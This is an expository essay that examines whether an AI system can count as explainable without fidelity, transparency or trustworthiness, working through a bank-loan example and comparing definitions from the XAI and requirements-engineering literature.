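# Can an AI system be called explainable if it lacks fidelity, transparency or trustworthiness?

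## What it means to explain an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how people can understand the outputs of AI systems. Researchers pursued this aim before the field had its name. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis, so a doctor who doubted the result could read them. Many later systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for a single prediction, as Molnar (2025) points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, and no person can follow them all.

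Roughly, a system is explainable when information about it can enable a person to understand it. People disagree about how much more explainability requires. A 2023 survey reports an argument that an AI agent is explainable only if it supports properties such as fidelity (how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour), transparency and trustworthiness.

The vocabulary is unsettled too. Many writers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing. *Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, does so explicitly. In a technical specification on the subject, the standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability and note that some circles call the same concept interpretability. Other writers distinguish the terms. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines them separately, but the definitions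 differ in little more than wording. One concerns providing meaning in understandable terms, and the other providing information that helps a person understand.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model takes an applicant's yearly income, savings and existing debt as inputs and returns a score. The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant called Ines earns $40,000 a year, has $3,000 in savings and owes $12,000. Her score is 52, so the bank turns her down. Small loan models of this kind are common in the research literature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses one with age, income and account balance as its inputs.

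When Ines asks why the bank refused her, she could be asking about this one decision or about how the bank scores people in general. Somebody else might want to know how accurate the model is. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and found that authors wanted many different things explained: a system's reasoning, its internal parameters, its intentions, its performance, and its knowledge about the user. They conclude that explainability has several complementary definitions, and they cite earlier work arguing that a system may be explainable in one respect but not in another. For example, the bank might be able to tell Ines exactly why it refused her without knowing why the model does badly on, say, self-employed applicants.

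The explanation also doesn't have to come from the model that produced the score. Leue and colleagues build this separation into their definition. In their example, a smart coffee machine fails to fill an order, and the customer later learns from a phone app that the machine was still cleaning itself. At the bank, the explainer could be a second program that runs after the model, or a loan officer with a printout. Whether "the system" is explainable can therefore depend on whether the second program counts as part of it.

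An explanation also has an addressee, the person or group it is meant for. Chazette and colleagues list loan officers among a system's users and loan applicants among its affected parties, alongside developers, regulators and the people who decide to deploy it. These groups need different things. A developer can change the model, so ISO/IEC recommend explanations that refer to its inner workings, which may mean nothing to an outsider. A loan applicant gets more from an explanation about things she can understand and control, and the specification allows that an explanation for her may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the inner workings. An explanation can leave out most of those workings and still describe the system's behaviour correctly, so this allowance is smaller than it looks. Still, an explanation that suits one addressee can be a poor one for another.

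### Readable models and black boxes

The bank could have built its model in two different ways. One is a scorecard that starts at 30 points, adds one point for every $1,000 of income and two for every $1,000 of savings, and subtracts two for every $1,000 of debt. Ines scores 30 + 40 + 6 − 24 = 52. She can check the sum by hand and see what would have changed it. Researchers call such a model interpretable by design. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognises only a small set of interpretable models: linear models like the scorecard, decision trees (branching sequences of questions that end in an answer) and if-then rules.

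The other way is a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees. Suppose the bank's forest has 500 large trees and also gives Ines a 52. A reader could follow any single path through a tree, but nobody could hold all 500 trees in mind, so the forest is a black box. A black box does not have to be secret. ISO/IEC distinguish a "closed box", from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs, from an "opaque box", which has no intelligible structure even for someone with full access. The bank's forest would still be opaque if the bank gave Ines a printout of every branch.

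The bank can instead produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure generates for a finished model. Many of these procedures vary the inputs, record what happens to the output and summarise the results, without examining the model's internal workings.

The boundary between the two approaches is blurry, as Molnar's examples show. Logistic regression is usually treated as readable, yet its coefficients need further processing before anyone can read them as odds or probabilities. Large collections of "boosted" trees are a standard example of an unreadable model, but if the developer allows each tree only one split, the result is close to a sum of separate effects, one per input. Models also become harder to understand as they grow. If the bank's scorecard had 300 inputs, Ines could still look up the weight on her debt, but she would no longer grasp the whole. Molnar would reserve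 the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models, if for anything.

An explanation also has a scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of Ines's application. A global explanation covers the model as a whole, and a regulator would want one when looking for discrimination across thousands of applicants. The scorecard supplies both at once, but the forest needs a separate explanation for each. "Global" also has a stronger and a weaker sense. Guidotti and colleagues speak of global interpretability when a person can follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. The global methods in Molnar's chapter describe only how a model behaves on average over a set of data. Such an average can be correct and still not help Ines, because debt might matter little for most of the bank's applicants and yet be the reason it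 refused her application.

### Surrogates, attributions and counterfactuals

Post-hoc methods come in dozens of varieties, but three types recur throughout the debate.

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one. The bank could run 10,000 old applications through the forest, record the scores, and fit a small decision tree to those scores instead of to the customers' actual repayments. The tree then stands in for the forest when people ask how the forest works. A surrogate can imitate the complex model on all inputs or, as in the popular method LIME, only on inputs similar to a single applicant's.

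A feature attribution divides one prediction among the inputs, called features. On the scorecard, suppose the average applicant earns $46,000, has saved $5,000 and owes $7,000, which gives a score of 72. Ines scores 20 points lower: 10 because of her debt, 6 because of her income and 4 because of her savings. For a linear model, these differences are what Molnar and others call Shapley values. The calculation is much harder for a forest, where the widely used method SHAP computes or estimates the values by averaging how much each input shifts the score across the possible combinations of the other inputs.

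A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), using the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Under the scorecard, Ines would learn that the bank would have lent to her if she had owed $8,000 instead of $12,000. This would give her a target but almost no information about how the model arrived at 52.

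### Functional and non-functional requirements

Before software engineers build a system, they write down its requirements, which they commonly sort into two groups. Functional requirements state which services the system must provide and how it must react to particular inputs. The textbook extract in O'Reilly's *Functional and non-functional requirements* describes non-functional requirements as constraints on those services, and many engineers also use the term for general qualities such as security or ease of use. For the loan system, returning a score for every completed application is a functional requirement, while returning it within two seconds is a non-functional one.

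Non-functional requirements are harder to handle in practice. People tend to ask for qualities in loose terms like "secure" or "easy to use", and most qualities other than performance have no generally agreed measure, as *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) notes. The division between functional and non-functional requirements is also less clear than it sounds. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) took the non-functional requirements from 11 industrial specifications, split them into 530 single items and reclassified them. Three quarters described the system's behaviour, and the two-second limit would also count as behaviour under their scheme. One item labelled non-functional was a requirement for an online help function.

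Requirements engineers usually class explainability as a non-functional requirement, according to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025). The label makes sense because "applicants can find out why the bank refused them" describes how well the system serves people, much as "applicants find the form easy to use" does. But somebody still has to build the part that explains. Chazette and colleagues, who class explainability as non-functional, observe that a system needs new components to generate explanations and that these can make it harder to maintain. Leue and colleagues call it a crucial non-functional requirement, and the first thing they then require is a means of producing explanations. In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), Obaidi, Droste and colleagues mention tooltips, contextual help and tutorials as ways to deliver explanations inside an app, all of which a developer would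 recognise as features.

Distinguishing explainability, which is a quality of the system, from an explanation feature in its software mostly resolves the puzzle. The bank could add a page headed "Why was I refused?" that loads promptly but gives reasons no applicant can follow, and the system would still not be explainable. Or it could print the scorecard on the back of the application form, which would give applicants what they need without any such feature. In the 2023 survey's argument, "functional" refers to how well an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, so a software engineer who takes the word to mean a type of requirement is likely to misread it.

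### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and degrees

If a system without fidelity is not explainable, then fidelity is a necessary condition of explainability. A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. If the bank accepts applications only from adults, for example, being an adult is necessary for getting a loan but not sufficient.

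Counterfactual explanations show the reverse case. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they state a change that is sufficient but not necessary for a different decision. Paying off $4,000 of debt would lift Ines to 60 points, but so would saving another $4,000 or earning another $8,000. Each change is sufficient only if everything else stays the same. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who learns that an account balance of $14,000, up from $4,000, would secure the loan. She plans to save the difference over two years. By then she is 34, and because age is one of the inputs, the bank may refuse her again if its model is irregular enough, even though the original explanation was formally correct.

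Necessary and sufficient conditions call for different counterexamples. One clear case of an explainable system that lacks fidelity would refute the claim that fidelity is necessary. A system whose explanations match the model perfectly but that no one can understand would show only that fidelity is not sufficient. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness, their mathematical test of whether an explanation carries any information about a model's behaviour, as a "necessary condition" on explanation algorithms. Their claim is about the algorithms, so extending it to whole systems would require a further argument.

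The disputed properties mostly come in degrees, which complicates the question. *Interpretability* adopts a definition of the word as the *degree* to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, so one model can be more interpretable than another without either being simply interpretable or not. Fidelity also varies by degree, since a small tree might agree with the bank's forest on 97 applicants out of 100, or on 60. "Lacks fidelity" could therefore mean having none, like a program that prints reasons at random, and few people would call the forest explainable because of such a program. It could also mean falling below some level, in which case somebody has to set that level, and an auditor may need a higher one than Ines does.

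## The claim that both kinds of property are required

Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, set out to classify explanation methods by how well they suit every kind of user, including people with no technical training. Only three sentences of their survey deal directly with the properties of explainability. They call some properties functional, such as fidelity, and others non-functional, such as transparency, understanding, reasoning and trustworthiness. They report an argument that an AI agent is not explainable "if it does not support both properties", and cite four works for it. They neither defend the argument nor say whether they accept it.

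They define XAI as a system of elements, with supporting methods and behaviours, which ensures that AI agents and their outputs "are understood and trusted by relevant users" in a given application domain. Understanding appears in both this definition and their list of properties, but fidelity and transparency appear only in the list. The definition also includes trust, which is an attitude, while the list includes trustworthiness, which means deserving that attitude. A bank could win an applicant's trust with a friendly letter that misdescribed its model. Someone could therefore accept the definition and still reject the claim that fidelity is necessary.

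The survey's treatment of transparency is also awkward. Early on, Emamirad and colleagues complain that people confuse explainability with transparency. They write that explainability concerns a rationale that end users understand, while transparency concerns an understanding of the computation itself. Later they list transparency among the properties of explainability. These positions are consistent, since one thing can require another without being the same thing, but the survey gives no reason why explainability would require transparency.

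Software engineers would sort the properties differently. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses "functional adequacy" for whether an agent's output satisfies the task. An engineer would see fidelity as a quality, since it measures how well an explanation works, and producing a line of reasoning as more like a feature. It is safest to treat the survey's two labels as names for two lists. The non-functional list is mixed, because transparency belongs to the model, understanding to a person, and trustworthiness to the whole system.

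### Where the citations lead

The closest match to the survey's wording is in Doran, Schulz and Besold's *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), a position paper that sorts AI systems by how much insight they give users. A short passage discusses the "external traits" that people want from explainable systems, including confidence, trust, safety, ethicality and fairness. Doran and colleagues write that "some authors argue" that a system without such traits is not explainable. They add that the traits depend on the user as well as the model, which Emamirad and colleagues also say just before they report the argument.

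The survey adds the functional half of the claim, since fidelity is not one of the position paper's external traits. It also treats Doran and colleagues as a source for the claim, though they were reporting other people's view. Parts of their paper count against it. They allow that a system can be comprehensible while its mechanism stays opaque. They also doubt that completeness is always desirable, because a doctor may reasonably simplify a diagnosis, build on a patient's partly inaccurate ideas, or leave out worrying details that make no difference to the treatment. They do support one item on the survey's list, reasoning, since they hold that a truly explainable system would produce its own line of reasoning instead of leaving that to the user.

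Doran and colleagues cite only Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) for the view of "some authors", and the survey cites a later version of the same essay. Lipton finds five things in the literature that people hope to gain from interpretable models: trust, knowledge of causes, transferability (a model's continuing to work in new conditions), useful information, and fair and ethical decisions. Some of the papers that Lipton discusses treat interpretability as a prerequisite for trust. The sentence in Doran and colleagues reverses this by making trust a prerequisite for explainability. That doesn't follow, just as the bank's adults-only rule doesn't imply that a person without a loan is a child. Lipton isn't convinced that trust requires interpretability either, because if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, people should be able to trust a sufficiently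 accurate model that isn't interpretable.

Lipton also denies that interpretability is a single concept. Transparency, which Lipton divides into several levels, and post-hoc explanation are competing notions of it, and a model can satisfy one without the other. People, for example, explain their decisions to each other although nobody can follow the brain processes behind them. Lipton therefore asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to define it first, and anyone offering post-hoc explanations to state an objective and show that the explanations meet it. The necessity claim, as the survey reports it, meets neither request.

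The essay does give some support to the fidelity half of the claim. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He describes a system that learned to explain a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating human players' comments. Its explanations might not describe the agent's decisions faithfully, however convincing they sounded. This is a good reason to want fidelity, but Lipton doesn't address whether an unfaithful explanation is a bad explanation or not an explanation at all.

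Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, propose ways to measure whether explanations work, mostly by testing users. They hypothesize that good explanations help a user form a correct picture of the system, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If trust were part of the meaning of "explainable", there would be no need to test whether explainable systems produce trust, because they would do so by definition. Their view of explanation is also hard to fit to a fixed list of requirements. They write that being an explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements, and that what counts as one depends on the user's needs, knowledge and goals. When they tried out one of their scales, they deliberately wrote "bad" explanations that included incorrect statements, and still called them explanations.

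The best support for the claim comes from Hagras, in *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, the manuscript of a 2018 magazine article. Hagras defines an explainable AI as one whose actions people can easily understand and analyse, and insists that this must include lay users, because nobody else can check a system whose output only AI specialists can read. This makes understanding a requirement. Hagras also reports a point about fidelity from the creators of the surrogate method LIME, who held that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model, but that a meaningful one must at least be locally faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour for cases close to the one in question. Together, these passages come close to the claim that a system needs one property of each kind.

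They don't extend to the rest of the survey's list. Hagras writes that explainability "sits at the intersection of several areas of active research", which he lists as transparency, causality, bias, fairness and safety. He takes this list from a blog post by Casimir Wierzynski of Intel. Emamirad and colleagues use almost the same words but call the research areas properties. A research area is not a condition that a system can meet or fail to meet. Hagras's entry on safety, for instance, is the question of whether people can gain confidence in a system's reliability without an explanation. Intel's *Increasing Trust in AI Systems through Explainability*, a page for a podcast with Wierzynski, includes transparency in its description of explainable systems, but it presents greater trust as an opportunity that they offer. Hagras also quotes a UK Parliament committee, which said that the choice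 between technical transparency, explainability or both "will depend on the context and the stakes involved". The committee would not have offered that choice if it thought explainability required transparency.

Hagras (2023), in *Towards True Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Real World Applications*, argues for "true XAI" with full transparency and clarity in both the model and its output. This is closer to the necessity claim than anything in Hagras's 2018 article, the one the survey cites, but the word "true" implies that people also apply the term "XAI" to systems that don't meet this standard.

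Emamirad and colleagues take their non-functional properties from Nunes and Jannach (2020), *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, which covers 217 papers and was first published in 2017. Its taxonomy arranges the objectives of explanations on three levels. The top level contains stakeholders' goals, such as a company's goal of getting users to come back. The middle level contains qualities that users perceive in the system, including trust and perceived transparency. The lowest level contains the purposes of the explanation itself, such as explaining how the system reached its advice. Meeting an objective on one level can help to meet those above it. If the bank explains how its model works, Ines may come to see the bank as open, trust it more, and apply again next year.

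In this scheme, transparency can be a means to trust, and putting both on one checklist hides that connection. Nunes and Jannach also distinguish perceived from actual transparency, because users may wrongly believe they are seeing how a system works. They found only one purpose in 124 of the 190 techniques and tools whose purposes they examined. If every explanation had to serve every purpose on the list, it would be strange to design so many for only one.

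For fidelity, the survey cites a 2019 paper by a group at Pisa. In a related 2018 preprint, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues say that an explanation framework should have high fidelity, work with any model, express its explanations in logic, and cover both single cases and the model as a whole. They add that no existing proposal combines all four features. They were describing a goal, and they still call the existing methods explanations.

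The four citations therefore support the claim less than their number suggests, but the idea behind it also appears outside the survey. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) names interpretability, transparency, explicitness and faithfulness as the concepts that "make a system explainable". Faithfulness is another name for fidelity, so this list also includes both of the survey's kinds of property, though it omits trust.

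### Four readings of the claim

The phrase "both properties" is puzzling because it follows a list of five, and the survey's sentence can be read in at least four ways. Suppose the bank uses its random forest and writes to tell Ines that it would have lent to her if she had owed $8,000 instead of $12,000. This is true of the forest, and Ines understands it, but nobody at the bank can follow how the forest works, and nobody has checked whether it treats applicants fairly.

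On the *all-properties* reading, a system is explainable only if it has every property on both lists. The bank's system does not qualify, because it lacks transparency and perhaps trustworthiness. This reading is also impractical, because the survey's list ends in "among others", so nobody could confirm that a system had everything on it.

The *one-of-each* reading requires at least one functional and one non-functional property. The bank's system meets this requirement because the letter has fidelity and Ines understands it. This reading is weaker than the all-properties reading, so it is harder to refute. An explainable system that lacked transparency would refute only the all-properties reading, but one that lacked any fidelity would refute both.

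On the *some-degree* reading, a system needs every property, but only to some degree. It is hard to say what would count as having none of a property. If the forest refuses 70 out of 100 applicants, a surrogate that always predicts refusal will agree with it in 70 cases but reveal nothing about how it decides. "Some fidelity" must therefore mean more fidelity than a trivial rule would achieve. The minimum for transparency is just as unclear. The bank knows that its forest averages the outputs of 500 trees and which inputs the trees use, but it isn't obvious whether that counts as a little transparency or none.

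On the *purpose* reading, the requirement depends on what the explanation is for. Ines wants to know what she could change, and she learns this from the letter. A regulator looking for discrimination learns nothing from it. The same system is therefore explainable for Ines's purpose but not for the regulator's.

Several of the sources favour this last reading. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) traces the disagreement over the word "explainable" to distinct communities whose concerns are compatible but not identical, and who therefore have different requirements. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that trigger an explanation, from "How do I use it?" to "Why didn't it do z?", and an answer to one may be useless for another. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* takes the same approach to trust, examining which properties must hold in a given scenario. Emamirad and colleagues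 themselves write that developers need explanations to find and remove faults, while end users need reasons that justify a system's behaviour. Their definition refers to a "particular application domain" and "relevant users", so it fits the purpose reading better than the other three.

However, the purpose reading turns one claim into many, one for each purpose, so a bank could defend almost any explanation by choosing a purpose to match. Lipton demands that people state their objective and then show that they have met it. This is a sensible safeguard, provided that they state the objective before they design the explanation.

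### The strongest argument for the claim

None of the cited works gives an argument for the whole claim, but one can be built from material in them. The brackets show which property each premise introduces.

1. A system is explainable to a person only if some information about it can enable that person to understand it. (None: this premise fixes the term.)
2. Inaccurate information about a system's behaviour leads people to misunderstand it, so the information must be accurate enough. (Fidelity.)
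3. Information that a person cannot follow does not enable that person to understand the system. (Understanding.)
4. To understand a decision, a person must see how the inputs led to the output. (Reasoning.)
5. A person can see how the inputs led to the output only by inspecting the model's workings. (Transparency.)
6. A person cannot gain understanding from a system that does not deserve reliance. (Trustworthiness.)

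Premises 1 to 3 are enough to establish the one-of-each reading, because fidelity is on the functional list and understanding is on the non-functional list. The all-properties reading also requires the other three premises, plus further premises for any properties covered by "among others".

Premise 2, on accuracy, is plausible, but it depends on what "enough" means. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) divides fidelity into soundness (the explanation is truthful to the model) and completeness (it gives the information needed to compute the output for any input). The bank's letter is sound but far from complete, since nobody could work out another applicant's score from it. The argument needs only soundness, because true but partial information doesn't mislead anyone who knows that it is partial. Requiring completeness would exclude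 nearly every explanation of a large model. The doctor who builds on a patient's slightly wrong ideas casts doubt even on the need for soundness. If the patient comes away with correct expectations about the illness and its treatment, the explanation was accurate enough for that conversation, though not for a second doctor. Premise 2 was supposed to establish a general requirement, but how much accuracy is enough depends on the explanation's purpose, which brings back the purpose reading.

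Premise 3, on following the information, is almost true by definition. It makes explainability relative to a person. The health care paper likewise defines both interpretability and fidelity relative to a user, who may be a developer, an owner or a clinician. Hagras would add that it isn't enough for only specialists to understand a system, but this is a view about whom systems ought to serve, and it doesn't show that specialists fail to understand them.

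Premise 4, which concerns reasoning, holds only for some purposes. Doran and colleagues observe that the rules in a decision tree show how it reaches a decision but not why. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal may well need to know why, but Ines, who wants to know what to change, does not.

Premise 5 is the weakest premise for anyone who accepts that people can explain their decisions. It implies that every post-hoc explanation of a black box fails, even a true one that its reader understood and used. A person can learn how inputs affect an output by inspecting the system's workings, but also by changing the inputs and watching the result. The bank, for example, could have tested its letter to Ines by entering her application again with a debt of $8,000.

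Premise 6 confuses reliance on the explanation with reliance on the system. Pedreschi and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies accurately, but only by checking for snow in the background. Researchers knew it was untrustworthy because they had an explanation of how it worked. If explainability required trustworthiness, exposing this fault would have shown that the classifier was not explainable, which is absurd. A person does need good reason to rely on the explanation, but an explanation deserves reliance when it represents the model accurately, which premise 2 already requires.

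### Eleven methods against the two strictest readings

Emamirad and colleagues end their survey by assessing eleven XAI approaches, ticking each property that an approach supports. They don't use the ticks to decide which approaches yield explainable systems, but anyone who adopts either the all-properties or the one-of-each reading could.

| Method | Kind of method | Functional (fidelity) | Transparency | Understanding | Reasoning | Trustworthiness |
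|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xDNN | prototypes | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| CI&CU | multi-criteria decision | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| SFIMP | feature importance | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| DeepLIFT | feature importance | – | – | ✓ | – | – |
| LORE | surrogate model | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| XExplore | surrogate model | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| LIME | surrogate model | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| ARM | learned from explanations | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
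| GA2M | readable model | – | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Unnamed recommender | knowledge base | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Deep Tensor | knowledge base | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

On the all-properties reading, none of the eleven methods is explainable. Deep Tensor, which combines a neural network with a graph of background knowledge, comes closest, with ticks for all five properties except transparency. No method has ticks for both fidelity and transparency, so requiring only those two would still exclude them all. Someone who holds this reading can accept that result and conclude that the field has yet to produce an explainable system. But Emamirad and colleagues call all eleven "XAI approaches", so they evidently don't use "explainable" that strictly.

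If the claim requires only at least one property of each kind, five methods pass: LORE, XExplore, LIME, the recommender and Deep Tensor. Every method has a tick for understanding, so whether a method passes depends entirely on the fidelity column, and the table provides no test of whether a non-functional property is required.

The ticks for understanding also don't specify who can understand the explanations. Emamirad and colleagues label eight of the methods as suited to experts and only three (LIME, the recommender and Deep Tensor) as suited to novices, and say it is unclear whether novices could easily comprehend any of the explanations. At most three methods therefore pass for an addressee like Ines, and perhaps fewer. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) judges that LIME remains mainly a tool for developers, because its output contains technical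 terms and mathematical expressions that could hinder end users.

GA2M is the strangest failure, because its designers built it to be readable. Lipton cites their paper as an example of work that equates interpretability with understanding how a model works. If the bank used GA2M, the model would add up one curve for each input, plus adjustments for pairs of inputs such as income and debt, and an analyst could plot and inspect every part. Yet it has no tick for transparency or fidelity. The fidelity tick may be missing because the model serves as its own explanation. There is then no separate explanation to compare with it, so fidelity is either perfect or irrelevant, and neither possibility makes GA2M less explainable than LIME. That reasoning doesn't justify the missing transparency tick, especially as ARM has one. ARM learns from human explanations to put an agent's actions into words,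 much like the system whose comments Lipton thought might not match the agent's decisions.

Emamirad and colleagues give no rule for awarding a tick. They remark that only a few methods "discuss" fidelity, so a blank may mean that a method's creators never raised the subject, not that the method lacks fidelity. Their text and table also disagree in places. The text credits feature-importance methods with making a model's internal workings transparent, but neither feature-importance method in the table has a tick for transparency. The text treats "local" as another name for "model-specific", while the table labels five methods as both local and model-agnostic. How well a method scores also depends on which properties are chosen. In a dissertation that compared nine methods on heart disease data, Canha found that CIU, listed in the survey's table as CI&CU, best covered a different list of ten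 properties. In the survey it has only three ticks out of five and doesn't stand out. These faults make the table poor evidence against the claim, and equally poor evidence that six of the methods lack fidelity.

Another problem is that the claim is about AI agents, while the table rates methods. LIME works with any model and its explanations are local, so its fidelity has to be measured separately for each model and each case. It might describe the bank's forest well near one applicant and badly near another. Trustworthiness is even less a property of a method. If the bank applied LIME to a forest that discriminated against some applicants, the forest would still discriminate, and the tick in LIME's row would not be evidence that Ines should trust it.

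## How definitions of explainability differ in what they require

Suppose the bank could send Ines any of three documents about the forest's decision. A true letter says that the bank would have lent to her if she had owed $8,000 instead of $12,000. A false letter, just as easy to read, says that an income of $41,000 would have been enough, although the forest would still have rejected her application. The third is a printout of every branch of all 500 trees, which is accurate but far too long for her to follow. Whether any of these makes the bank's system explainable to Ines depends on the definition.

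### Explainable in what respect, and to whom

Chazette and colleagues define explainability using six variables. A system is explainable in some aspect, to an addressee in a context, if and only if some explainer enables the addressee to understand that aspect by giving a body of information. They settled on this wording after a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists, who had submitted their own definitions beforehand.

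| Variable | Meaning | In Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The thing that somebody wants to understand | The forest and the 60-point rule |
| Aspect | The feature in question, such as one decision or the overall accuracy | Why it refused her |
| Addressee | The person who needs to understand | Ines |
| Context | The situation, including the task, the stakes and any time pressure | She is deciding whether to apply again |
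| Explainer | Whoever or whatever supplies the information | A counterfactual program or a loan officer |
| Information | What the explainer supplies | One of the letters, or the printout |

Changing a single entry can change whether the system counts as explainable. If the aspect is the forest's accuracy for self-employed applicants, the true letter explains nothing about it. If the addressee is a regulator looking for discrimination, the letter explains too little. An explanation that Ines could work through in an evening may be useless to her in a two-minute phone call.

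Chazette and colleagues' definition builds on one in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019), which refers to a target group instead of a single addressee. Under the earlier definition, an explanation must work for any representative of the group. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) argue that one driver who can't read maps shouldn't settle whether a navigation system is explainable to drivers. They therefore judge by someone with the knowledge and abilities typical of the group. If Ines misread a letter that applicants can generally follow, the bank's system would still be explainable to applicants, but not to her. The bank needs the group version when it designs a standard letter.

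Definitions also differ in who may do the explaining. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) describes a diagnosis system whose findings a patient can't interpret until a physician translates them. Under the six-variable definition, the system can count as explainable to the patient, because a person may act as the explainer. But Chazette and colleagues are mainly interested in systems that explain themselves, and by that standard this one is explainable only if physicians are its intended addressees. A bank could therefore make a system that no applicant can understand count as explainable, without changing the software, by declaring loan officers its intended addressees.

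Of the disputed properties, the six-variable definition names only understanding, but it may still require fidelity, depending on what its terms mean. Bohlender and Köhl use "information" to mean only true information, and they say that a faithful explanation carries the relevant information while a made-up story doesn't. They also require real understanding, not just a feeling of it. The false letter fails both tests because it misdescribes the forest and leaves Ines expecting a loan at $41,000. Chazette and colleagues don't say that the information has to be true, so under their wording the false letter fails only if a falsehood can't produce understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether it can.

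In a catalogue of 57 qualities that explainability may affect, they list transparency and trustworthiness as qualities it improves. This suggests that they don't think a system needs both before it can count as explainable.

### Definitions that name fidelity

In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek call an AI system explainable if its model is readable by itself, or if an unreadable model comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. An interpretable explanation must be compact and give a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases. The bank's short scorecard meets this definition without a separate explanation. The false letter does not meet it because it is not faithful, and the printout does not because it is not compact.

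The true letter also falls short of the definition, because Markus and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it is complete as well as sound, and the letter is far from complete. It may fail on clarity too, because a program that searches for counterfactuals might point Ines to her debt and a nearly identical applicant to his savings. Applied strictly, the definition would exclude many methods that Markus and colleagues classify as explainable AI, including those that explain a prediction by showing similar examples. They probably don't intend this, since they also say that how much each property matters depends on why someone wants the explanation.

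They don't treat transparency as a further condition. They define a transparent model as one that is readable by itself, which makes transparency one of two routes to explainability. On the other route, hidden workings limit how accurately anyone can describe the model, but the fidelity condition already covers that. They don't make trustworthiness a condition either. Explanations can help a clinician notice that a model is unfair or fragile, but they can't guarantee that it is fair and robust, and a model could be both without any explanation.

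*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* has an even stricter condition for "interpretability", adapted from mathematical logic. Logicians interpret one theory in another by translating it so that every theorem remains valid. By analogy, interpreting an AI system means giving it meaning through a translation that preserves its original validity. Taken literally, this would rule out most surrogate models, including a small tree that agrees with the bank's forest on 97 applicants out of 100, because the translation changes the other three results.

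Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) give two definitions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, and only the first requires accuracy. They borrow the first, which describes an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Their own definition adds an audience but omits accuracy. It describes an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

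A defender could reply that the false letter makes clear only something that Ines mistakes for the forest's functioning. This is a fair reading, but it is hard to reconcile with other remarks in the survey. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count any means of reducing a model's complexity or simplifying its outputs as an XAI approach, and they say that the amount of simplification corresponds to how explainable the result is. Without an accuracy condition, a rule that refuses everybody could count as the most explainable substitute for the bank's forest, because it is the simplest one possible.

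### Reasoning as a requirement

Doran and colleagues sort systems into four kinds, and only the fourth meets their full standard:

- An *opaque* system gives its user no view of how it gets from inputs to outputs. The forest on its own is opaque to Ines.
- An *interpretable* system lets the user study and understand the mathematics of that step, as the scorecard does.
- A *comprehensible* system emits symbols, such as words or pictures, with which the user can relate the input to the output. The forest becomes comprehensible, at least to some degree, when the bank adds the true letter.
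- A *truly explainable* system produces a line of reasoning of its own, in terms of features that people understand.

Most systems fail to meet Doran and colleagues' definition because they lack reasoning. In one of their examples, a system recognises a picture of a factory and lists the objects it found there. The user still has to work out that these are things people often see in factories. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous, because users with different background knowledge may construct different explanations from the same list. They would add a reasoning engine that combines the list with a store of knowledge about how the objects are related and deduces the connection for the user.

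By this standard, the bank's scorecard is not truly explainable, because Ines has to draw her own conclusions from the sum. Markus and colleagues would accept the scorecard without further explanation. The proposed remedy could also satisfy the user and still lack fidelity. The store of knowledge is separate from the model, so the engine could deduce a sensible connection between machinery and factories that played no part in the model's decision.

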